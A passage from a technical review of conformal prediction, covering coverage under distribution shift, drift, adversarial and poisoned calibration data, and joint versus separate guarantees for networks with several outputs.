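Coverage without recalibration varies widely in other studies. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023), quantile regression intervals with a 95% target covered between 57% and 95% of test values, depending on the data set. Barber and colleagues trained on 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 other counties, as a forecaster on election night might. Conformal intervals with a 90% target covered the true change in 74% of those counties when built on a least-squares model and in 78% when built on quantile regression.

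### Drift over time

When the data change gradually, recent examples are a better guide to the next one than old ones. Barber and colleagues give the calibration example from j steps ago a weight of ρʲ, with ρ slightly below 1, and the infinite score a weight of 1. Because these weights are fixed in advance, the guarantee still holds exactly if the data are exchangeable.

If the distribution moves by at most ε per step in total variation distance, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1−ρ), which is two percentage points for ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001. If the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago, coverage falls by at most ρᵏ, which for ρ = 0.99 is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300. A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old examples faster, but it relies on fewer examples and so usually gives wider intervals.

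"Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability" reports experiments with full conformal prediction and a linear model at a 90% target, using weights that shrink by a factor of ρ = 0.99 for each step back in time. In one version the weights affected only the threshold, and in another they also affected how the model was fitted.

| Data | Equal weights: coverage, width | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
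|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two abrupt changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Australian electricity transfers | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |

Weighting the threshold alone recovers coverage by widening the intervals. Updating the model as well improves the predictions, which makes the intervals narrower than the original ones. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the electricity data to make them exchangeable, the equal-weight method reached 89.9% coverage, so drift explains its shortfall on the original data.

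Gibbs and Candès proposed a different remedy in 2021, which adjusts the miscoverage level after each prediction. Let errₜ be 1 if the set at step t missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't. The level for the next step is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the level settles only when the method misses one time in ten.

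The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. Over T steps, the total change in the level is γ times the difference between Tα and the number of misses. The level cannot wander far, because at or below 0 the method returns every possible answer and cannot miss, and at or above 1 it returns the empty set and must miss. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Dividing by γT gives

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

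With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the average error is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 0.9 points after 10,000. With γ = 0.05, it is within 1.9 points after 1,000 steps, but the sets change size more abruptly.

This result makes no assumption about the data, which may come from an adversary. It requires the true answer to arrive soon after each prediction, which suits electricity demand but not a diagnosis that takes years to confirm. It also concerns only the average over time, so the user still needs a good score and should watch for infinite and empty sets.

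### Several examples from one source

Neighbouring frames of a video resemble one another, as do scans of the same patient. If a random split puts some frames of a video in the training set and others in the calibration set, the model has in effect already seen the calibration frames. Their scores are then too low, which makes the threshold too low for a new video.

Lawal and colleagues measured this on simulated sensor readings from jet engines, where the task is to predict how many cycles remain before failure. They calibrated once on whole engines held out from training and once on readings drawn at random from all the training engines. Both tests used new engines and a coverage target of 95%.

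| Method | Calibrated on whole engines: coverage, worst group | Calibrated on random readings: coverage, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain residuals | 96%, 90% | 90%, 78% |
| CQR | 95%, 85% | 93%, 81% |

The groups are bands of remaining life. Random readings also made the intervals 10% to 30% narrower, so a user who compared only widths would have preferred the faulty procedure.

The remedy is to assign whole units, such as engines or patients, to either training or calibration. This assumes that the units are exchangeable with the new ones. To keep the guarantee exact, the user can draw one random example from each calibration unit, so n becomes the number of calibration units. With 50 patients and 40 scans each, n is 50 instead of 2,000, and the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is about 4 percentage points instead of 0.7. Using all 40 scans makes better use of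 the data, but the simple rank argument no longer applies. If the model will only be used on new scans of the same patients, a random split of scans is appropriate.

### Calibration data reused for training or tuning

Calibrating on examples that were also used for training breaks exchangeability even if the data never change, and coverage falls as the overlap grows. If a share f of the calibration examples was in the training data and the model has memorised them, their scores are zero. All of the misses allowed in calibration then fall among the other examples, so coverage on new data is about 1 − α/(1−f). At α = 0.1, coverage is 89% with an overlap of 10%, 80% with an overlap of 50%, and close to zero with an overlap of 90% or more.

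A small overlap between the training and calibration data is nearly harmless. So is tuning one or two numbers on the calibration set, as shown in experiments on RAPS penalties. The usual remedy is a separate split, which leaves less data for training. Methods such as jackknife+ and CV+ avoid most of this loss by scoring each example with a model fitted without it. They require exchangeable data and several model fits, and they guarantee coverage of only 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α, although actual coverage is usually close to 1 − α.

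### RAPS on new collections of images

ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible, yet classifiers are less accurate on it. In the RAPS experiments of Angelopoulos and colleagues, ResNet-152's accuracy was 78.3% on the original validation images and 67.0% on ImageNet-V2.

Recalibrating on 5,000 of the new images and testing on the other 5,000, again with a 90% target, gave RAPS coverage of 90.0% with ResNet-152 and between 89.8% and 90.1% across all nine classifiers. The average RAPS set for ResNet-152 grew from 2.11 labels on the original images to 5.69 on the new ones, while the fixed-size rule went from 2.63 to 7.18 and APS from 10.4 to 27.2. Recalibration restored the guarantee without retraining the network, and the larger sets reflect the network's greater uncertainty on the new images.

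In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) calibrated a threshold on the original ImageNet images for 90% target coverage, then applied it without recalibration to three other datasets. These were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

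| Test images | ResNet-152: LAC | APS | RAPS | ViT-B: LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 82% | 86% | 78% | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| ImageNet-R | 53% | 72% | 53% | 58% | 84% | 68% |
| ImageNet-A | 18% | 40% | 17% | 49% | 80% | 64% |

RAPS lost about 12 points of coverage with ResNet-152 on the mildest shift. APS lost less because the network tends to spread probability over many labels when an image is unfamiliar, which enlarges the APS sets. The penalty that keeps RAPS sets small on familiar images prevents this growth, so RAPS loses coverage sooner. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* found the same ordering for newer networks, with APS close to its target across several versions of ImageNet and RAPS often well below it.

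The gap widens on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white sketches, where *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) reports 64% coverage for APS and 38% for RAPS and LAC.

Recalibrating on even 100 labelled images from the new source helps, because the coverage error from such a small calibration set is usually smaller than the drop in coverage on ImageNet-V2. When no labels are available, Yilmaz and Heckel adjust the threshold by comparing the network's confidence on old and new images.

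1. Find the confidence level that the top label fails to reach on a fraction α of the new images. Suppose that at α = 0.1 this level is 0.3.
2. Find the share of calibration images whose top label is also below 0.3. Suppose this is 4%.
3. Recalibrate on the old labelled images with α = 0.04 instead of 0.1, which raises the threshold.

The full method combines this estimate with a similar one based on the most confident predictions. It nearly closed the coverage gap for LAC on several shifted versions of ImageNet. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that the approach works in a simplified model with two classes and two features, but they stress that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage on new data without labels. They also compared their method with likelihood-ratio weighting on a shift from photographs to infographics. Weighting did better when the calibration data included images in every style,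 and slightly worse when they contained only photographs.

*Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) instead enlarges sets according to the network's uncertainty on the new images. On ImageNet-V2, coverage rose from 81% to as much as 91%, while the average set grew from 2.5 labels to at least 7.6. On some datasets, the method's strongest version exceeded the target coverage, so its sets were larger than necessary.

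### Small changes made to mislead the model

An attacker can change a network's output by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. Against conformal prediction, the attacker can raise the true label's score above the threshold, which removes that label from the prediction set, or lower the scores of many wrong labels, which makes the set too large to be useful. Gendler and others showed in 2022 that ordinary conformal prediction loses its coverage under such attacks, as *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recounts.

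Certified defences guarantee coverage against every change to the input up to a chosen size r, not just known attacks. They find the most that such a change can add to a score and raise the threshold by that amount. The method of Gendler and others computes this amount using randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over noisy copies of the input.

1. Replace the score of each label with its average over many copies of the input, each with random normal noise of standard deviation σ added to the pixels.
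2. Apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, to the average. Averaging over noise makes the result change slowly, so a change of size r in the input moves it by at most r/σ.
3. Compute the threshold q from the transformed scores of clean calibration examples.
4. For a new input, which may have been altered, return every label whose transformed score is at most q + r/σ.

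The true label's score on the unaltered input is at most q with probability at least 1 − α, and the attack can add at most r/σ, so a threshold of q + r/σ keeps coverage at 1 − α or higher. For example, if σ = 0.25, r = 0.125 and q corresponds to an average LAC score of 0.80, the uncorrected set contains labels with an average probability of at least 0.20, so it has at most five. Adding r/σ = 0.5 to q lowers the probability cutoff to 0.09, which allows up to eleven labels. A larger σ reduces the correction, but the extra noise makes the images harder to classify, which also enlarges the sets.

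The average also has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, which multiplies the computing time, and an exact guarantee must allow for the sampling error. Later work has concentrated on these drawbacks. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Yan and others proposed transforming the scores after training and training the network for the purpose, and each method significantly reduced the size of the sets.

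*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy of each input for both calibration and prediction. It certifies the coverage of the whole procedure instead of each score. If the sets have coverage c on clean inputs with added normal noise of standard deviation σ, their coverage under an attack of size r is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ). With r/σ = 0.5, a user who wants 90% coverage under attack must calibrate at 96.3%. RAPS sets for ResNet-152 on clean ImageNet images more than double in size between 90% and 95% coverage, so calibrating at 96.3% would also more than double them, even before the noise reduced accuracy.

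*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs change by at most a known multiple L of the change in the input, instead of adding noise. If the score has the same property, the defence adds L × r to the threshold, and each prediction needs only one pass through the network. However, the user must train such a network, and the restriction can reduce its accuracy.

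Users who prefer to keep their conformal sets small can use the same limit to audit ordinary sets. Suppose 900 of 1,000 clean test examples have scores of at most q, and 840 have scores of at most q − 0.05. An attack that can raise scores by no more than 0.05 leaves those 840 covered, so coverage under attack is about 84% or more. After allowing for sampling error, the certified coverage is about 80%, with 95% confidence. The paper's guarantee holds for all attack sizes at once, so the user does not need to choose r in advance.

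Certified defences do not solve natural shifts. Yilmaz and Heckel argue that small pixel changes are a poor model of the difference between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and that protecting against the worst case makes prediction sets needlessly large when the actual shift is mild.

### Corrupted calibration data

An attacker who can edit the calibration set can shift the threshold by changing only the labels, because the scores depend on them. Replacing correct labels with wrong ones usually raises the scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets. Relabelling the hardest examples with the network's top choice lowers their scores and the threshold, which reduces coverage.

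The threshold depends only on the ranks of the calibration scores, which limits the damage from corrupted scores. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If an attacker lowers the 50 highest scores to zero, the threshold becomes the 851st smallest original score, and coverage falls to 85%. In general, changing m scores moves the threshold by at most m positions. A user who expects at most 50 corrupted examples can therefore use the 951st score and keep 90% coverage, but when the data are clean, coverage is 95% or more and the sets are larger than necessary. Attacks that inflate the sets are harder to withstand, since raising 100 scores to infinity makes the ordinary threshold infinite.

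This defence fails if the attacker also corrupts the training data, because a changed model can shift every score. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) gives certificates for changes to both training and calibration data. For the calibration data, its method divides the examples into subsets, builds a prediction set from each, and returns the labels that a majority of the sets contain. Each altered example can affect only one vote. With eleven subsets, a label in all eleven sets therefore keeps its majority after any five alterations, and a label in eight keeps it after any two.

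Each subset has only an eleventh of the calibration data, so its threshold is less stable. The vote also weakens the coverage guarantee. The vote excludes the true label when at least six of the eleven sets miss it. Each set misses the label with probability at most α, so the vote excludes it with probability at most 11α/6. A plain majority vote over 90% sets therefore guarantees only about 82% coverage, and the individual sets need a higher coverage target to restore the 90% guarantee.

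## Separate guarantees for each output of a network

The guarantees so far concern one predicted quantity, but many networks predict several from the same input. Users commonly run CQR or RAPS on each output separately. Each prediction set then contains its true value at the chosen rate, but the chance that all the sets do so at once may be much lower.

### One network, several thresholds

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict five things about each new patient. The numeric outputs are the length of stay in days, the cost of treatment and the haemoglobin level at discharge. The categorical outputs are the main diagnosis, with 40 possible labels, and the destination after discharge, with six. The outputs share the network's early layers, called its body, and each has its own group of final units, called a head. A numeric output needs two units for CQR and a categorical output needs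 one per label for RAPS, so the five heads have 52 units.

Dheur, Bosser and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Joint Prediction Regions for Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes*, studied networks that read a sequence of past events, such as the entries in a health record, and predict the time (numeric) and type (categorical) of the next event. They tested CQR on the time alone and adaptive prediction sets on the type alone, as well as prediction regions for the two together.

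The separate procedure applies split conformal prediction once to each output j, using the same n calibration examples. Numeric outputs use the CQR score, and categorical outputs use the RAPS score, with λ and k_reg fixed beforehand for each categorical output. Each output gets its own threshold qⱼ and prediction set Cⱼ(X).

The thresholds have different units. They might be 0.8 days for the length of stay, $1,200 for the cost and 0.96 for the diagnosis. If the examples are exchangeable, then for every output j,

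P(Yⱼ ∈ Cⱼ(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

with the usual upper bound when there are no ties. The rank argument applies to output j's score as it does to any other, even though the outputs share a body, because training fixed the body before calibration. All five thresholds can come from the same n patients, because the statement about output j involves only qⱼ.

Sharing the calibration set means that one unlucky draw can lower the coverage of several outputs together. With many outputs, some thresholds will be too low even if the outputs don't share a calibration set. For example, with 1,000 calibration examples, a 90% target and 100 outputs with independent scores, the lowest true coverage among the outputs is typically about 87.5%.

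### How often all the sets are right

Joint coverage is the probability that every output's set contains its true value for the same input. For numeric outputs, the separate intervals form a box with one dimension per output. *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (2025) aims for these boxes because they are easy to interpret, and counts a box as correct only if every interval contains its output's true value.

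Suppose that each of m outputs has a coverage of exactly 1 − α. The probability of at least one miss is no smaller than the probability that one particular output misses, which is α. It is also no larger than the sum of the m miss probabilities, mα, because the sum counts an input with two misses twice. Therefore

max(0, 1 − mα) ≤ joint coverage ≤ 1 − α.

If the misses are independent, joint coverage is (1 − α)ᵐ. The lower bound still holds when some outputs have coverage above 1 − α, but the upper bound can then rise slightly, by less than 1/(n+1) when there are no ties.

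The hospital's three CQR and two RAPS outputs each have 90% coverage, so the probability that all five sets are correct for a patient lies between 50% and 90%. It is 59% if the misses are independent. Among 100 patients, each output misses about ten. All five sets are correct for 90 patients if the outputs all miss the same ten, and for only 50 if no two outputs miss the same patient.

Ten outputs can each have 90% coverage while their joint coverage is zero. Suppose a network with ten outputs is used in ten hospitals of equal size, and each output's prediction set always misses the true value in one hospital, a different one for each output, and always contains it in the other nine. Every output then has 90% coverage, but every patient has one set that misses the true value.

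| Outputs at 90% each | Lowest possible joint coverage | If misses are independent | Highest possible joint coverage | Average number of misses per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.003% | 90% | 10 |

The average number of misses, shown in the last column, is always mα, however the misses are related. This is because the number of misses is a sum of m indicators, each equal to 1 with probability α, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The relationship between the outputs affects only how often misses occur on the same input. The probability of at least one miss is mα divided by the average number of misses among inputs that have any. For the five hospital outputs, that average is 1.22 under independence, so the chance of at least one miss is 0.5/1.22, or 41%.

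Misses often occur together because an input that is hard for one output tends to be hard for others. Suppose a network has five outputs, half of the patients are easy and half are hard, and the outputs miss independently within each half. If every output misses 20% of the hard patients and none of the easy ones, each has 90% coverage and joint coverage is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 66%. If the sets instead adapt so that every output misses 10% of both kinds of patient, joint coverage falls to 59%. Improving each output's coverage at individual inputs can therefore lower joint coverage.

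Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, warn against assuming that outputs are independent, because dependence can also make the joint error higher than independence would imply. Joint coverage is easy to measure by counting the test examples for which every set contains the true value. With 1,000 test patients and a joint coverage near 59%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.

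The same arithmetic applies to a chain of models. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) calibrates three stages that find names in a text, link them to a knowledge base and classify them, each at 90%. All three scores were within their thresholds for 86.5% of test inputs, compared with the 73% expected if the stages were independent. With six synthetic stages the figure was about 53%, which matches 0.9⁶. These figures illustrate how the thresholds combine, but they do not measure coverage of the true labels, because the scores use the model's confidence in its top answer instead of the true label.

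Outputs can also have different miscoverage levels, in which case joint coverage is at least one minus the sum of the levels. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) applies CQR to each component of the stress inside a material, which in three dimensions is a table of nine numbers. It states that coverage of each component carries over to the full table, but this holds only at the lower level given by the bound. If each of the nine components has 90% coverage, the guaranteed coverage for all nine together is only 10%.

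### Forecasting a surgical instrument

Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, measured both kinds of coverage on videos of pituitary surgery. Their network takes 64 frames from an endoscope and predicts the angle and length of the instrument's movement over the next eight, with length measured relative to the size of the image. The point forecasts were rough, with an error of 47° for the angle and 0.2 for the length.

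For CQR, the researchers froze the trained body and added quantile heads for each output. They calibrated the angle and the length separately, both with CQR and with plain residuals. The last column below is the product of the two measured coverages, the joint coverage expected under independence.

| Target for each output | Score | Angle: coverage, width | Length: coverage, width | Both right | Product |
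|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | CQR | 59.5%, 69° | 60.4%, 0.19 | 33.2% | 36% |
| 60% | Plain residuals | 59.7%, 79° | 59.5%, 0.25 | 31.0% | 36% |
| 70% | CQR | 69.4%, 104° | 69.2%, 0.24 | 45.8% | 48% |
| 70% | Plain residuals | 69.8%, 112° | 67.9%, 0.31 | 43.8% | 47% |

Each output's coverage came close to its target, and CQR gave narrower intervals than plain residuals throughout. But at the 60% target, the two CQR intervals both contained their true values only a third of the time. Adjusting the thresholds to account for there being two outputs brought joint coverage back to about 60%, but made the angle interval more than twice as wide.

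Joint coverage was two to five points below the product in all four rows, so misses on the two outputs did not tend to occur together. This may be because the outputs are hard to predict in different situations. When the instrument barely moves, the length of the movement is easy to predict but its direction is almost random. Longer movements have a clearer direction, but their length is harder to predict. However, the differences are smaller than the variation between repeats, so they could also be due to chance.

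Sangalli and colleagues had 144 videos, each from a different patient, but used most of them to train the models. That left six patients for calibration and four for testing. They reshuffled these ten patients 20 times and reported the average. Across the reshuffles, the coverage of the length intervals had a standard deviation of 10 to 13 percentage points. Because every reshuffle uses the same ten patients, this spread does not show how the results would vary with new patients.

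They argue that exchangeability holds because they sample the calibration data at random and the network has no memory between sequences. But sequences from one operation resemble one another, so it is safer to treat the patient as the exchangeable unit. With one random sequence from each of six calibration patients, a finite threshold can guarantee at most 6/7 coverage, or about 86%, whichever score the method uses. Six patients are therefore too few to support a 90% guarantee for new patients. The drop in joint coverage is more believable than the exact figures, because two roughly independent sets with 60% coverage should both be right about 36% of the time.

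The paper also misstates the joint coverage guarantee for k outputs as "at most" 1 − kα, when it should be "at least" 1 − kα. At the 60% target, with k = 2 and α = 0.4, the lower bound is 20%, and the measured joint coverage of 33.2% satisfies it.

### Why users stop at separate sets

Calibrating all the outputs together requires examples with every label. Suppose each of the hospital's five labels is present in 80% of records, independently of the others. Out of 1,000 records, each output has about 800 calibration scores, but only about 328 records are complete. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends its joint method to handle missing output values. Separate calibration needs no special handling, but each guarantee applies only to patients like those who have that label. If doctors measure haemoglobin mainly in patients who have bled, the calibrated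 haemoglobin intervals may cover too few or too many of the other patients.

Some networks have so many outputs that joint coverage is not a sensible goal. Wen and colleagues cite several methods that build an interval for every pixel of a reconstructed medical image. A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels, and 90% intervals miss about 6,554 of them on average. A radiologist who wants to see which regions are doubtful may accept that. Joint coverage would require much wider intervals, because an image with even one missed pixel would count as a failure.

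Different people may also use different outputs. A ward manager planning beds needs the length of stay, and the finance office needs the cost. Each has an error rate of 10% on the figure they use, and neither benefits from the wider intervals needed to cover both figures at once.

Separate sets are enough when each decision uses one output that the user chose in advance, or when the harm from misses adds up across outputs. If a miss on output j causes a fixed loss cⱼ, the expected total loss is the sum of each cⱼ times that output's miss rate, whether or not misses on different outputs tend to occur together.

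### Decisions that combine outputs

Booking a rehabilitation place for a particular week requires both the right destination and the right length of stay. If the prediction set for each has a 90% coverage guarantee, the guarantee that both sets contain the true values is only 80%. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) argues for joint regions because decisions that depend on several outputs together need more than an error bar for each.

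Separate sets also don't account for which combinations of answers are likely. In a health record, the next event might be a prescription refill within days or a check-up in six months. Combining a set that contains both event types with a time interval that covers both dates also allows a refill in six months. Dheur and colleagues found this approach simple but overly conservative, and their joint method excludes unlikely pairs.

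If we combine the separate intervals for several outputs to get an interval for a quantity calculated from them, it can be too wide and its guarantee too weak. Suppose a network predicts two energies, and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The 90% intervals extend 1.64 either side of each prediction. When both intervals contain the true energies, the true difference is within 3.29 of the predicted difference, but the separate guarantees only ensure that this happens at least 80% of the time. The correlated errors mostly cancel in the difference, so 90% of the true differences are within 0.74 of the prediction.

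Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, describe this problem in materials science, where a predicted energy difference is often more accurate than the energies themselves. They calibrated predicted energies of silicon crystals at 75% coverage and used them to calculate one elastic constant, a measure of stiffness, for two slightly different crystals. Separate calibration gave sets that either covered too little or were too large. Sets that used the predicted correlations between the energies were nearly diagonal, reflecting the crystals' almost equal constants.

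If the user knows beforehand which calculated quantity matters, a simpler solution is to make it an extra output with its own threshold and its own score, such as the gap between the true and predicted energy differences. The rank argument then guarantees 1 − α coverage for that quantity. This doesn't help when the user chooses the calculation later, or needs the intervals for many calculated quantities to be correct at once.

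### Reporting only some outputs

Separate guarantees can also fail when a user reports only the interesting sets. Suppose a network predicts 100 laboratory values for a patient and flags those whose interval lies entirely outside the normal range. It correctly flags the three abnormal values but also flags two normal ones by mistake. If the other 98 intervals contain the true value, only three of the five flagged intervals do, compared with 98 of all 100.

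Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, found a similar effect when they selected examples instead of outputs. They built 90% intervals for house prices and then kept only the houses that a selection rule picked. The intervals contained the true price for 61.5% of those houses. They measured this problem with the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value.

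One correction, which Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed in 2005 for confidence intervals, widens each reported interval by multiplying α by the share of candidates selected. If α is 10% and a rule picks 10 houses out of 100, each interval needs 99% coverage. For conformal intervals, Bao and colleagues replace the number selected with the smallest number that the rule could have selected while still including the house in question. They prove that this keeps the false coverage rate at or below α when the examples are independent draws and the selection cutoff does not depend on the calibration set. The resulting intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

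Their own method also applies the selection rule to the calibration houses and computes the threshold from only the selected ones. This raised coverage of the selected houses to 91.4%. The false coverage rate is at most α when the examples are independent draws and the rule treats calibration and test examples alike, as a fixed cutoff does. Rules such as "the ten cheapest test houses" need further adjustments.

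These proofs concern different houses with one output each, and do not automatically extend to several outputs for one patient. But the same idea works if a fixed rule uses the network's raw predictions to decide which outputs to report. The patients for whom the rule reports output j form a group defined in advance, so a threshold computed from the calibration patients in that group guarantees 1 − α coverage for output j whenever the rule reports it. The rule cannot use the final prediction sets, because their size depends on the calibration data. For example, it can report the diagnosis when the top probability exceeds 0.8, but not when the prediction set has one label.

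Like any separate group threshold, this reduces the available calibration data. If the rule reports an output for 5% of patients, 1,000 calibration patients give only about 50 scores. A joint guarantee avoids this problem for any rule, because if all the sets contain their true values, so do the reported ones.

Stopping rules raise the same problem. An MRI scan can collect data in rounds, compute new prediction intervals after each round, and stop when the intervals are narrow enough. With five possible rounds and 90% coverage guaranteed for each, the separate guarantees ensure only 50% coverage at the round where the scan stops. Wen and colleagues propose a scheme for such scans that guarantees coverage at the final round.

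### One threshold for all outputs

Some methods pool the scores of all outputs and aim for average coverage, the mean of the m per-output coverages. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach*, forecast next-day solar power so that a data centre can schedule its work. Their network has a shared body with a separate head for each output, and they apply a two-sided version of CQR in two ways. One method gives each output its own thresholds, and the other pools the scores of all outputs to set thresholds that they share.

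The proof of average coverage for the pooled method relies on the claim that scores are exchangeable across outputs as well as across examples, which is generally false. Errors at noon are usually larger than errors at dawn, so swapping the two changes the joint distribution. Even if scores had the same distribution at every hour, scores from the same day would still be related in a way that scores from different days are not.

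The pooled formula can fail. Suppose there is one threshold and the target is 90%. All 24 hours of a day have the same score, and there is only one calibration day. The formula treats the 24 scores as separate examples and picks the 23rd smallest, since ⌈25 × 0.9⌉ = 23. That threshold equals the calibration day's score. A new day's score exceeds it half the time, and all 24 sets then miss, so average coverage is 50%.

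Conformal risk control restores the guarantee with a small change to the formula. It bounds the average of a loss instead of the probability of a miss. Angelopoulos and Bates use it on images with several correct labels, to include 90% of those labels on average. Here the loss Lᵢ(q) is the share of example i's outputs with scores above q. The method needs only exchangeable examples and a loss that never increases as q increases.

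1. Choose the smallest q for which (L₁(q) + … + Lₙ(q) + 1)/(n+1) is at most α. The added 1 is the largest loss that the new example could have. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) describes this as the smallest setting at which the average loss over n+1 examples is certain to be below α.
2. Imagine also a threshold q\* that uses the new example's actual loss in place of the 1. Since q assumes the worst, q is at least q\*.
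3. The value of q\* does not depend on which of the n+1 examples is the new one, so the new example's expected loss at q\* is at most α. Its loss at the larger threshold q is no higher.

With m outputs, this puts the threshold at position ⌈m(n+1)(1−α)⌉ among the nm pooled scores, whereas the pooled formula gives ⌈(nm+1)(1−α)⌉. With 24 outputs, 300 calibration days and α = 0.1, the positions are 6,502 and 6,481 out of 7,200, and the pooled formula loses at most 0.3 points of average coverage. Its error matters only when there are few calibration examples. A finite threshold at 90% coverage still needs at least nine examples, however many outputs each has. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) explains that with one output, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

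If every output has at least 90% coverage, so does the average, but the average can be 90% when some outputs have less. Suppose ten of the 24 hours are dark and the network always correctly predicts zero for them. If average coverage is 90%, the pooled method's intervals miss the true value in an average of 2.4 hours a day, all during the 14 hours of daylight, when coverage is only 83%.

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, pooling made the data centre's operation about 1.5% cheaper than separate thresholds did at the 90% level. Demand exceeded supply 6% of the time with pooling and 7% without it, but these rates are not comparable because the 6% is an average over all constraints and the 7% is the rate for the worst one. The paper does not report the worst rate under pooling, so it is unclear whether the saving came from making some hours less reliable.

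Pooling the raw scores of the hospital's five outputs is also unsuitable because they have different units. A pooled threshold of 1.5 would move each end of the length-of-stay interval by 1.5 days and each end of the cost interval by $1.50. Before pooling, the scores would need a common scale, fixed without using the calibration data.

The loss can also reflect what matters in the application. Fisher and colleagues designed two losses for risk control that favour covering most components of a prediction, because sets that must cover every component can become far too large when a prediction has many. The guarantee still allows the misses to be concentrated on a few inputs. In the hospital example, average coverage could be 90% with all five sets correct for nine patients and all five wrong for the tenth.

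## Methods that restore a joint guarantee

Separate CQR and RAPS sets with a 90% target for each of the hospital's five outputs guarantee only that all five sets contain the true values at least half the time. Raising this joint guarantee to 90% requires larger sets. The increase needed depends on how often the sets miss on the same patients, and the methods below differ mainly in how well they use that overlap.

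### Dividing the error rate between outputs

The Bonferroni correction calibrates each of the m outputs at miscoverage level α/m instead of α. The miss probabilities then add up to at most α, so joint coverage is at least 1 − α. This holds for any dependence between the outputs and any mix of CQR and RAPS scores. The derivation in *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2025) uses only this sum, although the paper lists Bonferroni among the corrections that presume independence.

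The hospital could also divide the total error rate unequally, allowing 4% for the diagnosis, because a stricter target would add many labels to its prediction set, and 1.5% for each of the other four outputs.

With m outputs, a finite threshold requires at least m/α − 1 calibration examples. At α = 0.1, that is 49 examples for five outputs and 999 for 100 outputs. With 100 outputs and exactly 999 examples, each output's threshold is its largest calibration score, so one mislabelled record can widen every interval for an output.

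Bonferroni also lengthens the intervals. If an output's errors are normal, its 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the prediction. For joint coverage, this rises to 2.33 with five outputs and to 3.29, twice as far, with 100. The increase is larger for long-tailed errors. If the size of the errors follows an exponential distribution, each interval is three times as long with 100 outputs as with one.

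Much of this width may be unnecessary. Five intervals with 98% coverage each have 90.4% joint coverage if they miss independently, but 98% if they always miss the same patients.

The Šidák correction gives each output a miscoverage level of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), which is exact for m independent outputs. It also works for scores with positive lower orthant dependence, meaning that the chance that all m scores are low is at least the product of their separate chances. This inequality applies to fixed thresholds, so with dependent outputs the guarantee is approximate until the calibration set is large. The assumption is plausible when some inputs are hard for every output, but it can fail. In the surgical-instrument study, joint coverage was slightly below the product of the separate coverages.

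The Šidák correction gains little over Bonferroni. At α = 0.1, the miss rate it allows each output is at most about 1.05 times Bonferroni's, and with 100 outputs it lowers the minimum calibration set from 999 examples to 949. In the experiments of Timans and colleagues, both corrections gave identical intervals on two of three data sets, probably because the two formulas round to the same position in the sorted scores. With 227 calibration examples and three outputs, for example, both select the 221st smallest score.

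### One threshold on the largest score

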